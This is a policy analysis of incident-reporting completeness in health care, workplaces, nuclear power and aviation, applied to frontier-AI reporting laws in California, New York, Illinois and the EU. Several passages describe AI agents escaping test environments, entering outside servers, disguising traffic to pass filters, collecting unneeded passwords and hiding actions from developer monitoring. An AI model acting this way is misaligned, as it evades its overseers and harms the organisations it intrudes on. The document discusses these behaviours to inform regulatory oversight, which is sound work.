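The figure also doesn't show that drug companies break the law, because the review did not measure how well they comply with their own legal duty to report reactions they learn about. A company can report only the reactions it hears about, so if doctors tell neither the company nor the authority, it can comply fully while most reactions go unreported. An AI developer depends on its customers in a similar way once a model runs on their systems, where the developer may see little of what the model does.

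General practitioners reported serious reactions somewhat more often than reactions overall. In the five of ten general-practice studies that separated them out, the median share of serious reactions that went unreported was 80%, compared with 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%, based on the five of eight studies that allowed the comparison. Another 19 studies looked at particular combinations of a drug and a serious reaction, and their median was 85%.

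Reporting rates for severe drug reactions vary widely between studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare and often fatal reaction in which the skin detaches. The country had 674 episodes over six years, and the national programme received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian hospital, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Because this figure comes from a single hospital, it may reflect unusually attentive staff. A study of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction, found reports for 47.5%.

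*Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared hospital statistics for 1996–2000 with reports to the Yellow Card scheme, the United Kingdom's system for collecting reports of suspected drug reactions. For 20 types of reaction, the number of Yellow Cards ranged from 0% to 130% of the number in the hospital statistics. For fatal reactions the range was 7% to 168%, which seemed to suggest that deaths were less under-reported.

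A system cannot receive 168% of the cases that occurred, so for some reactions the hospital statistics must have missed cases, or the two sources must have classified them differently. Barrow and colleagues compared totals in matched categories, so a ratio of 100% could arise even if the two sources listed entirely different patients. Their result is a reasonable hint that doctors report more of the deaths, but it doesn't measure how complete the reports are.

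Later work has concentrated on why doctors don't report adverse drug reactions. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updated a 2009 review that had strongly linked under-reporting to what professionals know and believe about reporting. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that a reaction a clinician recognises at the bedside may still never reach the national system.

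### Late device reports and missing ship accidents

Medical device manufacturers are legally required to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), generally within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it has malfunctioned. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined how often manufacturers met this deadline, using initial reports they filed between September 2019 and December 2022. There were 13,587 reports of deaths, 1,552,268 of injuries and 2,866,693 of malfunctions (HealthDay, 2025).

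Manufacturers sent most of these adverse event reports on time, but 9.1%, or about 400,000, arrived after more than 180 days, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, adds that nearly 30% of reports came late or had missing or invalid dates. Without a valid date, the FDA can't tell whether a manufacturer met the deadline.

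Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*, so an industry average is a poor guide to any one manufacturer. The problem would be worse with frontier AI, which has so few developers that one firm's habits could dominate the statistics. An authority should look at each developer's delays separately.

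The study doesn't measure how many device incidents go unreported. Everhart and colleagues examined only reports that manufacturers had filed, so a manufacturer that never filed any would not be counted as late. The deadline, like SB 53's, also starts at discovery, so an incident that is never discovered is never late. An editorial published with the study, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), therefore calls for active surveillance using data from routine health care.

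Some evidence suggests that manufacturers hear of only a fraction of events. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals about medical devices. About 45% said they had encountered an adverse event, and about 17% said they had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different sets of studies, and results varied widely between studies. If both figures described the same people, about 38% of those who had seen an event would have reported at least one. The share of events reported could be much lower, because someone who saw ten events and reported one would count as having reported.

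OSHA also has trouble enforcing its reporting deadlines. The Labor Department's auditors examined 21 deaths and severe injuries that employers had reported 2 to 47 days after the incident, and found that OSHA should have imposed a penalty in 17 of them but had not. Late reports make incidents harder to investigate, because by then the employer may have repaired the machine and witnesses' memories will have faded.

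At sea, Hassel, Asbjørnslett and Hole (2011) examined accidents that are missing from official databases. A crew will almost certainly notice that its ship has run aground, so most of these cases probably go missing after someone has noticed them. A missing record doesn't show who failed to pass the case on. The captain may not have told the owner, the owner may not have told the country where the ship is registered, or officials there may have received a report and never entered it. An AI authority that checks its database against an outside list will have the same problem unless it also logs everything it receives.

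### Whether severe harm is reported more often

Hospital data give little sign that severe harm is recorded more reliably than milder harm. This matters because an authority could tolerate gaps in its data on mild cases if severe ones nearly always came to light. In the 2008 sample, staff had recorded 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient (11%), compared with 14% of the remaining events. Eighteen events are too few to settle the matter, but a comparison of all the serious events with the temporary ones found no significant difference (p = 0.738). The study of patients from 2018 likewise found that hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm. In the Mediterranean, however, larger shipwrecks were more likely to appear in the record of deaths.

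Reporting to the authorities was no better. Six of the reportable events in the 2008 sample contributed to a patient's death, and hospitals reported none of them to the state. The three events they did report involved temporary harm: an allergic reaction, a fall and a pressure ulcer. In the 2018 sample, hospitals had recorded two events that contributed to deaths and were reportable under state rules, but the states received no report of either.

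Whether staff report an event seems to depend more on how easily they can recognise it than on how severe it is. Ward staff report a fall with no lasting injury because they all know what a fall is, while a fatal bleed in a patient on blood-thinning drugs may go unreported because it looks like a known risk of the treatment. Severe workplace injuries tend to be obvious, yet the Massachusetts employers reported only a third of the worst amputations. Severity can discourage employers from reporting an injury they know about, because a serious accident is more likely to bring an inspection.

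AI incidents could follow either pattern. If an agent deletes a customer's database, everyone involved will know within hours. If an agent gradually collects passwords it doesn't need for its task, each step may look like ordinary work, even though this could be the more dangerous incident. Even if deleted databases are reliably reported, an authority can't assume it would also hear about the passwords. It has to check the reporting of severe and inconspicuous incidents directly, and it should expect few cases to check.

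| Regime | Who reports | Where cases get lost | Are severe cases better reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital harm, reports to US states (2008 sample) | Hospitals, by law | Mostly at recognition: hospitals had recorded only 4 of 35 reportable events | No sign of it: hospitals reported none of the six events that contributed to deaths |
| Hospital harm already on record (2018 sample) | Hospitals, under state law or Medicare rules | At recognition of the legal criteria and at filing: hospitals reported 5 of 15 events | No sign of it: two events that contributed to deaths went unreported |
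| Severe workplace injuries | Employers, by law | After noticing: some employers don't know the rule, some workers fear reprisal, and some firms don't file | Not in Massachusetts, where employers reported 32% of the most serious amputations |
| Drug reactions | Doctors and other health professionals, voluntarily | At recognition and at the decision to file | Yes in general practice; little sign of it in hospitals |
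| Medical devices | Manufacturers, by law | Filing is often late; the study of late reports could not count events that manufacturers never heard about or never filed | Unknown, because the study measured delay among filed reports |

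## Where mandatory reporting comes close to complete, and why

Some reporting duties work much better than those for hospitals and workplaces. The reasons are easiest to see in American infectious-disease law, because researchers have measured its results disease by disease. *Endemic, Notifiable Bioterrorism-Related Diseases, United States, 1992–1999* explains that each state decides which diseases its doctors and laboratories must report. *Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed 33 studies from 1970 to 1999 that measured how complete this reporting was. The studies gave 56 estimates for 21 diseases, ranging from 9% to 99%. Completeness depended most strongly on the disease, averaging 79% for AIDS, sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis, and 49% for all other diseases.

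### Why one kind of duty gives such different results

Disease reporting is more complete where local programmes look for cases in order to prevent or control the disease, as they do for AIDS, other sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis, according to *Lesson 5*, a training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Rosenblum and Buehler's *The Completeness of AIDS Case Reporting, 1988* found high completeness across six sites and in every major demographic group. But searching for cases is expensive, and health departments mostly reserve it for eliminating a disease, for short investigations and for seasonal problems.

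Reporting may also be more complete when a disease is alarming. The CDC suggests that for rare, serious diseases such as rabies, plague and botulism, reporting "might approach 100%" of diagnosed cases. It cites no measurement, but the claim is plausible. A doctor treating botulism, for example, needs antitoxin that may be available only from the health department, so reporting the case helps the patient.

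Seriousness alone doesn't seem to be enough to make reporting complete. Meningococcal disease is a bacterial infection that can kill within hours. *Completeness of Neisseria meningitidis reporting in New York City, 1989–2010* (Arakaki, Ngai and Weiss, 2016) compared the city's reports with hospital discharge records and estimated that 41% of cases had been reported to the health department. The true figure is probably higher, because a third of the hospital records checked for 2008 to 2010 lacked supporting documentation. If the same proportion lacked it over the whole period, and every case on both lists was genuine, completeness would be about 62%.

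Completeness also depends on how easily staff can tell that a case meets the definition. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) examined 53 diseases at eight large health-care systems and found completeness below 50% for 49 of them. It was about 45% for salmonellosis, which a laboratory can largely confirm with one culture, and 3% for toxic shock syndrome, which requires at least four symptoms and has no specific laboratory test.

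North Carolina's percentages understate how complete reporting was. The researchers counted patients by the diagnostic codes in hospital records, and some of them were wrong. Nine patients were coded as having smallpox, which has been eradicated. A separate check found that only 29% of the tuberculosis codes were correct, and adjusting for this would raise completeness for tuberculosis from 7% to about 24%. The researchers also excluded patients who had already been reported before the hospital diagnosed them. The contrast between salmonellosis and toxic shock is more informative than either figure, though wrong codes may explain part of that contrast too.

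Completeness also depends on whether researchers measure it against confirmed cases or all infections. CDC reproduces figures for shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut, in the United States in 1975. Of every 100 infected people, 28 saw a doctor, 9 gave a sample, 7 tested positive and 6 were reported to the health department. Reporting was therefore about 86% complete for confirmed cases but only 6% for all infections. *A Comparison of the Completeness and Timeliness of Automated Electronic Laboratory Reporting* (Overhage, Grannis and McDonald, 2008) cites a study by Harkess and colleagues that found a similar figure for confirmed cases in Oklahoma. The authorities there received reports of 69 of 80 positive cultures. Laboratories reported 67 of them and doctors 3, with one reported by both.

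The CDC's suggestion that nearly 100% of rabies and plague cases are reported likewise refers to diagnosed cases. The closest equivalent in AI is an incident that someone at the firm has already noticed. Disease reporting shows that a legal duty can bring most known cases to an authority.

### When nobody has to decide to report

After a positive test, somebody still has to recognise the result as reportable and send it. In 1998, Hawaii tested software that did both at three commercial laboratories, which supplied 70% to 80% of the state's laboratory reports. The software picked out reportable results and sent them to the health department every day. The department kept collecting paper reports so it could compare the two. Effler and colleagues (1999) published the results, and CDC's *Electronic Reporting of Laboratory Information for Public Health* (1999) contains Effler's interim account,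 which covers five types of laboratory finding over five months.

The software produced 2.3 times as many reports as paper did, and they arrived four or five days earlier. Reports of salmonellosis rose by about 60%, reports of shigellosis doubled, and reports of less recognisable infections rose even more. We would expect this pattern if paper reporting had been missing cases because staff didn't recognise them as reportable.

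Only 74% of the system's daily transmissions arrived on time, and one cause of failure was an accidentally unplugged computer. About 12% of the 11,000 records were negative, not reportable or otherwise wrong, and staff spent considerable time correcting them. But a daily schedule makes failures easier to detect than reporting only when something happens. If Monday's file doesn't arrive, the department knows on Tuesday that something has failed, but when a doctor sends nothing, it can't tell whether a report is missing.

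A larger test in Indianapolis seemed to show an even greater improvement. Overhage and colleagues combined records from the health department, hospitals and an automatic system that searched results from nine hospitals. In the first quarter of 2001, the automatic system found about 95% of the cases in the combined records, compared with 20% for ordinary reporting.

Some of that gain came from results that were not cases of disease. All 22 automatic reports of rubella came from routine screening of pregnant women, and four reports of Ebola came from a text-matching error. Chlamydia and gonorrhoea allow a fairer comparison, because a positive test usually means a current infection. The software found 95% of the known cases of each, while ordinary reporting covered 53% of chlamydia cases and 57% of gonorrhoea cases. The gain was smaller for shigellosis, where staff already reported 84% of cases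 and the software found 88%.

In Pittsburgh, software found more cases than paper reports did, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Automatic Electronic Laboratory-Based Reporting of Notifiable Infectious Diseases* (Panackal, M'ikanatha and colleagues, 2002) covered ten infections at eight hospitals and used capture–recapture to estimate 144 reportable cases. The software found 74% of them and paper reports found 65%. Of the 25 cases the software missed, 22 were missed because a technician typed the organism's name instead of its code. The software also mistakenly recorded a case of salmonella when a technician had entered "no" before the code.

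The software and the paper system missed different cases, however. Together they found 131 of the estimated 144, or 91%, many more than either found alone. A hospital that stopped paper reporting once the software was running would have lost this benefit.

Automatic reporting works best when one recorded result settles whether a case is reportable. Meningitis is harder to report automatically, as Overhage and colleagues point out, because a doctor has to interpret symptoms alongside the laboratory results. Automatic reporting also requires translating each laboratory's test names into standard codes. In Indianapolis, this took an experienced person about six months per laboratory, while the software cost about $40,000 to develop.

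### Reactors and airliners

American nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of declaring an emergency, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. They have four hours to report that they have begun a shutdown required by their technical specifications, and eight to report that a principal safety barrier has seriously degraded. In the more serious classes of emergency, they must also switch on a data link to the NRC.

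Many of the triggers are things that equipment does. A plant must report when a genuine signal makes its emergency cooling system discharge into the reactor's coolant, or when the system should have discharged and did not. It must also report when it decides to issue a press release about a safety matter or to notify another government agency, which makes the NRC less likely to find out after everyone else. Plants must also report events that they discover up to three years late.

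The NRC stations its own inspectors at every plant, and a plant cannot operate without a licence. A reactor that shuts down also stops supplying electricity, which the grid operator will notice, so a shutdown would be difficult to conceal. It is reasonable to presume that plants report nearly all such events, but this presumption rests on incentives and visibility rather than on a measurement of completeness.

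A licence and a resident inspector evidently don't guarantee complete reporting when the duty depends on an engineer's judgement. At the same plants, companies must also report defects in basic components that could create a substantial safety hazard, so somebody has to judge whether a faulty valve meets that test, perhaps before it has caused any trouble. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* analysed industry data in 2011 and found apparent unreported defects. The Office had closed all the audit's recommendations by 2018, which shows that it accepted the NRC's response but not that companies now report every defect.

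The number of nuclear reports also depends on which events the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires to be reported. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) changed the rules to reduce or eliminate reports of events with little or no safety significance, so a later fall in reports would not show that plants had become safer. The NRC wants immediate reports when it may have to act to protect the public, or when it needs accurate information to answer public concern.

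Airliner crashes are even harder to hide. A crash leaves wreckage and victims. Air traffic controllers lose contact with the aircraft, the airline has a list of people on board, and their families expect them home. Any of these would reveal a crash the airline failed to report. It is therefore safe to presume that authorities learn of practically every fatal airliner crash, but this too is an inference from the circumstances.

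Dolbeer estimates that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported. Wei and Heim add that in 7% of reports, air traffic staff supplied extra information about a collision that somebody else had also reported, so their reports improved the accuracy of the data as well as the count. We can infer little from the 91% estimate about how often crews report mistakes that only they could know about, which is why aviation also has a confidential scheme.

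### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

Seven conditions recur in the regimes where reporting is close to complete. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each and whether frontier AI meets it.

| Condition | Evidence that it improves reporting | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable event | Moderate: diseases with simple definitions did better in North Carolina, and unreported nuclear defects point the same way | Holds for visible damage, not for hidden misbehaviour |
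| Few and known reporters | Weak: nuclear plants fit, but nobody has isolated the effect | Holds for developers, not for their customers |
| A second independent witness | Good: two channels found 91% of cases in Pittsburgh, and wildlife strikes have many sources | Holds when an agent reaches outsiders; could be created elsewhere |
| Automatic transfer | Good where a recorded result defines the case; mixed overall | Could be created for some events |
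| Regular checking | Moderate: diseases with active programmes have higher completeness | Could be created |
| A licence at stake | Weak: nuclear plants fit, but hospitals are a counterexample | Does not hold under California's SB 53 |
| Feedback to reporters | Weak: CDC recommends it strongly but gives no measured effect | Could be created |

Frontier AI has few developers, so an authority can identify and contact every firm that should report. This is an advantage over disease reporting, which relies on thousands of doctors. But individual firms may still lack a reliable internal process for reporting. In North Carolina, completeness ranged from about 2% to 30% across just eight health-care systems, and having designated reporting staff made no measurable difference. *Completeness and Timeliness of Infectious Disease Morbidity Reporting* found that hospitals whose infection-control programmes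 described reporting as "non-routine" reported less promptly. A developer that reports twice a year may have the same difficulty.

Developers may also see little of what happens on their customers' systems. Wei and Heim observe that knowledge of AI incidents may be spread along the supply chain, as with pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centres and doctors all contribute information.

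The wording of a reporting duty can make some of the less obvious AI incidents easier to recognise. An AI law could follow the nuclear rules and name specific recorded events, such as an agent connecting to a forbidden address or a filter failing to block it. Staff could recognise these without first deciding whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Precise wording still won't help with events that leave no record.

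When an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, that organisation becomes a second witness, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. There is usually no second witness when the misbehaviour stays inside the developer's own network. If the developer rents computers from a cloud company, an authority could require that company to file its own reports, though this would help only if the company can see enough of what happens on those computers.

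Requiring a second party to report can also make the first less likely to do so. CDC lists the assumption that somebody else, such as the laboratory, will report among the reasons that doctors don't. When North Carolina extended its reporting duty to laboratories in 1998, reporting rose significantly, but overall completeness stayed at around 10% by one study's imperfect measure. The authority should therefore make clear that a report from one party does not excuse the other from reporting.

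Automatic transfer looks easier for AI than for medicine, because agents already run on computers that can record what they do. The main difficulty is deciding what to send. As of July 2025 there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to Wei and Heim, let alone a shared set of codes like the ones laboratories use. False alarms would also be a much bigger problem than they were in Hawaii. If one agent run in 100,000 contains a reportable incident, and a monitor catches every such run but wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, then in 10 million runs it would flag 100 real incidents and about 10,000 false ones. About 1% of its alerts would be real. The firm would have to review most alerts before sending them, which brings back the human decision that automation was supposed to remove. Automatically sending only a narrow class of clear-cut events seems more realistic.

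An authority could check developers' reporting regularly if it had access to their records and staff who understood them. Polio surveillance has a useful check in the benchmark for acute flaccid paralysis. According to CDC's *Chapter 18*, investigators in Latin America used it to identify areas where surveillance was too weak to conclude much from an absence of reported polio cases. Few other vaccine-preventable diseases have such an indicator; measles, for example, does not. Without one for AI, an authority would have to examine developers' records directly.

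SB 53 does not require developers to hold a licence that the state could withdraw. It is unclear how much this matters. American hospitals need licences too, but in the 2008 sample they reported only about 9% of the harm that state rules covered. A licence probably improves reporting most when the authority is likely to discover an unreported event, as with a reactor shutdown.

Giving reporters feedback would take little effort. Doctors told researchers they don't report partly because they hear nothing back and believe the health department does nothing with their reports. CDC recommends regular feedback that is relevant to each reporter's work. An AI authority could tell a developer whether others had seen the same failure and what had stopped it, which might make the next report seem worth filing.

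Even if an authority created all the missing conditions, AI reporting might still be less complete than the best disease reporting, because a developer reporting that its agent escaped is reporting its own failure. Doctors and laboratories did not cause the infections they report, and pilots are rarely to blame for hitting a bird. The developer's position is closer to that of a hospital reporting harm to its patients. Nuclear plants are the most encouraging comparison because they too must report their own failures, but the high completeness of their reports is presumed rather than measured.

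## Deciding what frontier developers must report, and how soon

Nuclear operators must report specific listed events, such as an emergency cooling system discharging into the reactor. The laws on frontier AI mostly list kinds of harm instead, so developers may not have to report an AI agent that breaks out of a test but does no damage, even if its behaviour is alarming.

Three American states have laws that require frontier AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois date and describes a common template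 behind all three laws.

The European Union's AI Act contains two more reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

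Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) but doesn't set a number of days. The specific deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. The guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* lists the deadlines and the recipient for reports under Article 73.

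| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same definition | 72 hours from concluding that an incident occurred, or from having enough facts for a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
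| Illinois, SB 315 | The same computing threshold | The same definition | 72 hours from having enough facts for a reasonable belief | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
| EU, Article 55 with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on what happened | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
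| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | "Serious incident" | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest or most widespread cases | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from a critical safety incident must tell an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, within 24 hours.

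The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the duty, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Knowing every firm that should report is one of the few natural advantages of AI reporting, and the EU's authority could lose it if the threshold stays unchanged.

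One grave incident could require separate filings in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels. Capture–recapture, which estimates the number of missing incidents from the overlap between lists, would be almost useless here because each firm would probably have the same compliance team write all its filings. An incident that the team never heard about would be missing from every list, so the lists would overlap almost perfectly even if firms missed most incidents.

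### What the American laws count

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a collection of AI laws, contains the statute's definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this "results in death or bodily injury". (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever holds them can run the model.)
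2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" occurs.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

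The second and fourth items depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The statute defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

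The first three items apply only once harm has happened. CalMatters summarises the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have occurred, which is true of those three items but leaves out the deception clause. That clause is the only part of the definition that requires developers to report dangerous behaviour that has hurt nobody.

The harm thresholds exclude some very serious events. If a poisoner followed a model's instructions and killed ten people, the developer would not have to report it. The model did what its user asked, so nobody lost control of it, and ten deaths are too few to meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. The developer would also not have to report the theft of its best model's weights if the thief had not yet used them to injure anyone.

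A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed the year before. The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's four-part definition almost word for word, so they share any gaps in it.

New York's original law was wider. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it also covered events suggesting that a model *could* cause critical harm. Examples included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and unauthorised access to the weights, even if no one was injured. Governor Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that replaced it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

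### What the European law counts

The AI Act's definition covers many more kinds of harm. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
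- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to make an incident reportable, and so is a sufficiently serious breach of someone's rights. The definition includes harm caused "indirectly", so it covers the poisoner's ten victims. But each item in the definition describes a result, so a model that deceives its developer and is caught before it causes harm would not normally count.

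This breadth makes the Act less clear. DLA Piper reports wide industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or undefined. To clarify them, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 bases the assessment of property damage partly on how permanent it is, and for the environment it borrows the idea of irreversible or long-lasting damage from existing EU directives, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). A firm would still have to decide whether a week without its customer database is "serious" harm. Hospitals in North Carolina almost never reported toxic shock syndrome, which has a complicated definition, and this suggests that uncertainty about what qualifies reduces reporting.

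The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself. But the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence. The Code could therefore be read as setting a deadline only for breaches that also cause one of the harms the Act lists, or as treating any serious breach as a serious incident. A cautious firm would report under either reading, but a firm that wanted to avoid reporting could use the first to justify it.

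The table applies both definitions to six invented events. Lawyers could contest several of the answers.

| Event | American state laws | EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights and hurts nobody | No | Probably, if the Code's breach category stands on its own |
| A poisoner uses a model's advice to kill ten people | No | Yes, if the advice contributed to the deaths |
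| An escaped agent destroys data worth $200 million | No, unless the deception clause applies | Probably, as serious harm to property |
| An employer relies on a model's advice and unlawfully rejects applicants because of their race | No | Probably, as an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations |
| An escaped agent moves a warehouse robot, which bruises a worker | Yes | Probably not, because the harm to health must be serious |
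| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring, and the developer stops it in time | Yes, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not |

Each definition covers some incidents that the other leaves out. A developer could have to report a model's deception to California but not to the EU, and the same model's part in ten deaths to the EU but not to California. If authorities compare their totals, any difference will partly reflect their definitions.

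### One escaped agent under every definition

Suppose a developer is testing how well an agent finds flaws in software. The agent gets out of the test environment, enters an outside company's server, reads some files and stops, without hurting anyone or damaging anything. This is a mild version of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026.

This episode doesn't meet the first three parts of SB 53's definition, because nobody has died or been injured and the loss is far below $1 billion. Only the part on deception could apply. The exemption for tests probably wouldn't help the developer, since it covers tests designed to elicit deception and this one was designed to elicit hacking. But the episode is reportable only if the agent deceived its *developer*. If it simply used an open network connection it found, it deceived nobody and the firm has nothing to report. If it disguised its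 traffic to get past a filter, the firm has to decide whether the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and most firms could honestly argue that it doesn't.

The answer would be the same in New York and Illinois. It would probably have been different under New York's original wording, because nobody asked the agent to enter the server.

Under Article 55, whether the developer must report the incident may depend on what was in the files. If they held only source code, it is hard to identify any of the listed harms. If they held customers' personal data, reading them might infringe data-protection obligations, which exist to protect a fundamental right. The developer might not know what the files held without asking the company whose server its agent had entered. A signatory to the Code would have reason to report within five days, because the Code covers serious cybersecurity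 breaches, but it could dispute whether this breach was serious. Article 73 would probably not apply, because a general-purpose agent under test is not a high-risk system unless someone has built it into one.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take a similar view of the real cases. They consider the Hugging Face attack reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed that attack to the AI Office, which is good evidence that a firm will report a famous incident but weaker evidence that it will report one that attracts little attention.

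So the invented case is probably not reportable in America and is arguable in Europe.

### When the clock starts

The real gaps between the deadlines can be larger or smaller than the stated ones, because the deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Under the Code, it starts when a provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the provider must report even if it has only a reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm.

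Suppose an escaped agent interferes with a factory's machinery and a worker dies. Ten days later, an engineer at the developer finds logs that make it reasonable to believe that the agent was responsible. On day 30, an internal inquiry confirms it.

- New York and Illinois would require a report by day 13.
- The Code would require one by day 20, because it allows ten days for a death.
- California would require one by day 25 if the firm discovered the incident when the engineer read the logs, or by day 45 if it discovered the incident only when the inquiry ended.

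California's wording therefore gives a firm some reason to investigate slowly, or at least to put off reaching a conclusion. A reasonable-belief standard removes much of that incentive. It will also produce some reports of events that turn out to be harmless, which seems acceptable if the authority expects them.

The rules also differ in what a firm must file by the deadline. California's reporting form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A firm could fill it in within an hour. If the firm later learns more, it "may" file an amended report, so the incident duty doesn't require it to tell the state what caused the incident. New York and Illinois use the same optional wording.

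The Code requires much more. The first report must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence for its involvement, what the firm has done in response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The firm must then provide updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and file a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The final report is the most valuable one for an authority that wants to learn from incidents, but the American laws don't require it.

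Two details of the European system will make it harder to count incidents from its reports. A firm may put several similar incidents into one report if they occur within the reporting period, so ten reports could describe ten incidents or thirty. The Commission's template also appears to lack a clear field showing whether a report is the initial, intermediate or final one, as act legal points out, though such a field would be easy to add. Without it, an official who can't tell an update from a new case will count some incidents twice.

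Neither the American form nor the Code's list includes the number of agent runs the firm carried out, so an authority can't calculate an incident rate from the reports without getting that number elsewhere. Large developers in the three states must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. These summaries needn't list incidents, but a state could collect run counts on the same schedule. California lets each developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office has to agree to it.

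### Harm or dangerous behaviour

Lawmakers have to decide whether developers must report only once someone is hurt or as soon as a model does something dangerous. The American laws mostly require reports after harm, but they also cover a narrow range of dangerous model behavior. Wei and Heim found that published proposals for AI incident reporting conflict over design and policy goals, so lawmakers have no expert consensus to follow.

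The best argument for a behaviour trigger is that luck often decides whether an escape does harm. An agent that escapes through a flaw in a test environment may reach a server that stores old photographs or one that runs a hospital's pharmacy. The flaw and the lesson for other developers are the same in both cases, but under a harm trigger the authority learns of the flaw only after an escape has done harm.

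Waiting can also destroy evidence. The Code's drafters note that by the time a firm becomes aware of a serious incident, information about the lead-up may be lost, overwritten or fragmented. Requiring developers to report escapes gives them a reason to keep logs of them.

A harm trigger has advantages, but the hospital evidence gives little support to the idea that it would make reporting more complete. Deaths and large losses are hard to overlook, outsiders often see them, and an engineer can recognise them without working out why the model acted as it did. Yet hospitals reported severe harm no more reliably than mild harm, and the only state reports in the 2008 sample came from Pennsylvania, whose duty covered harm of any severity.

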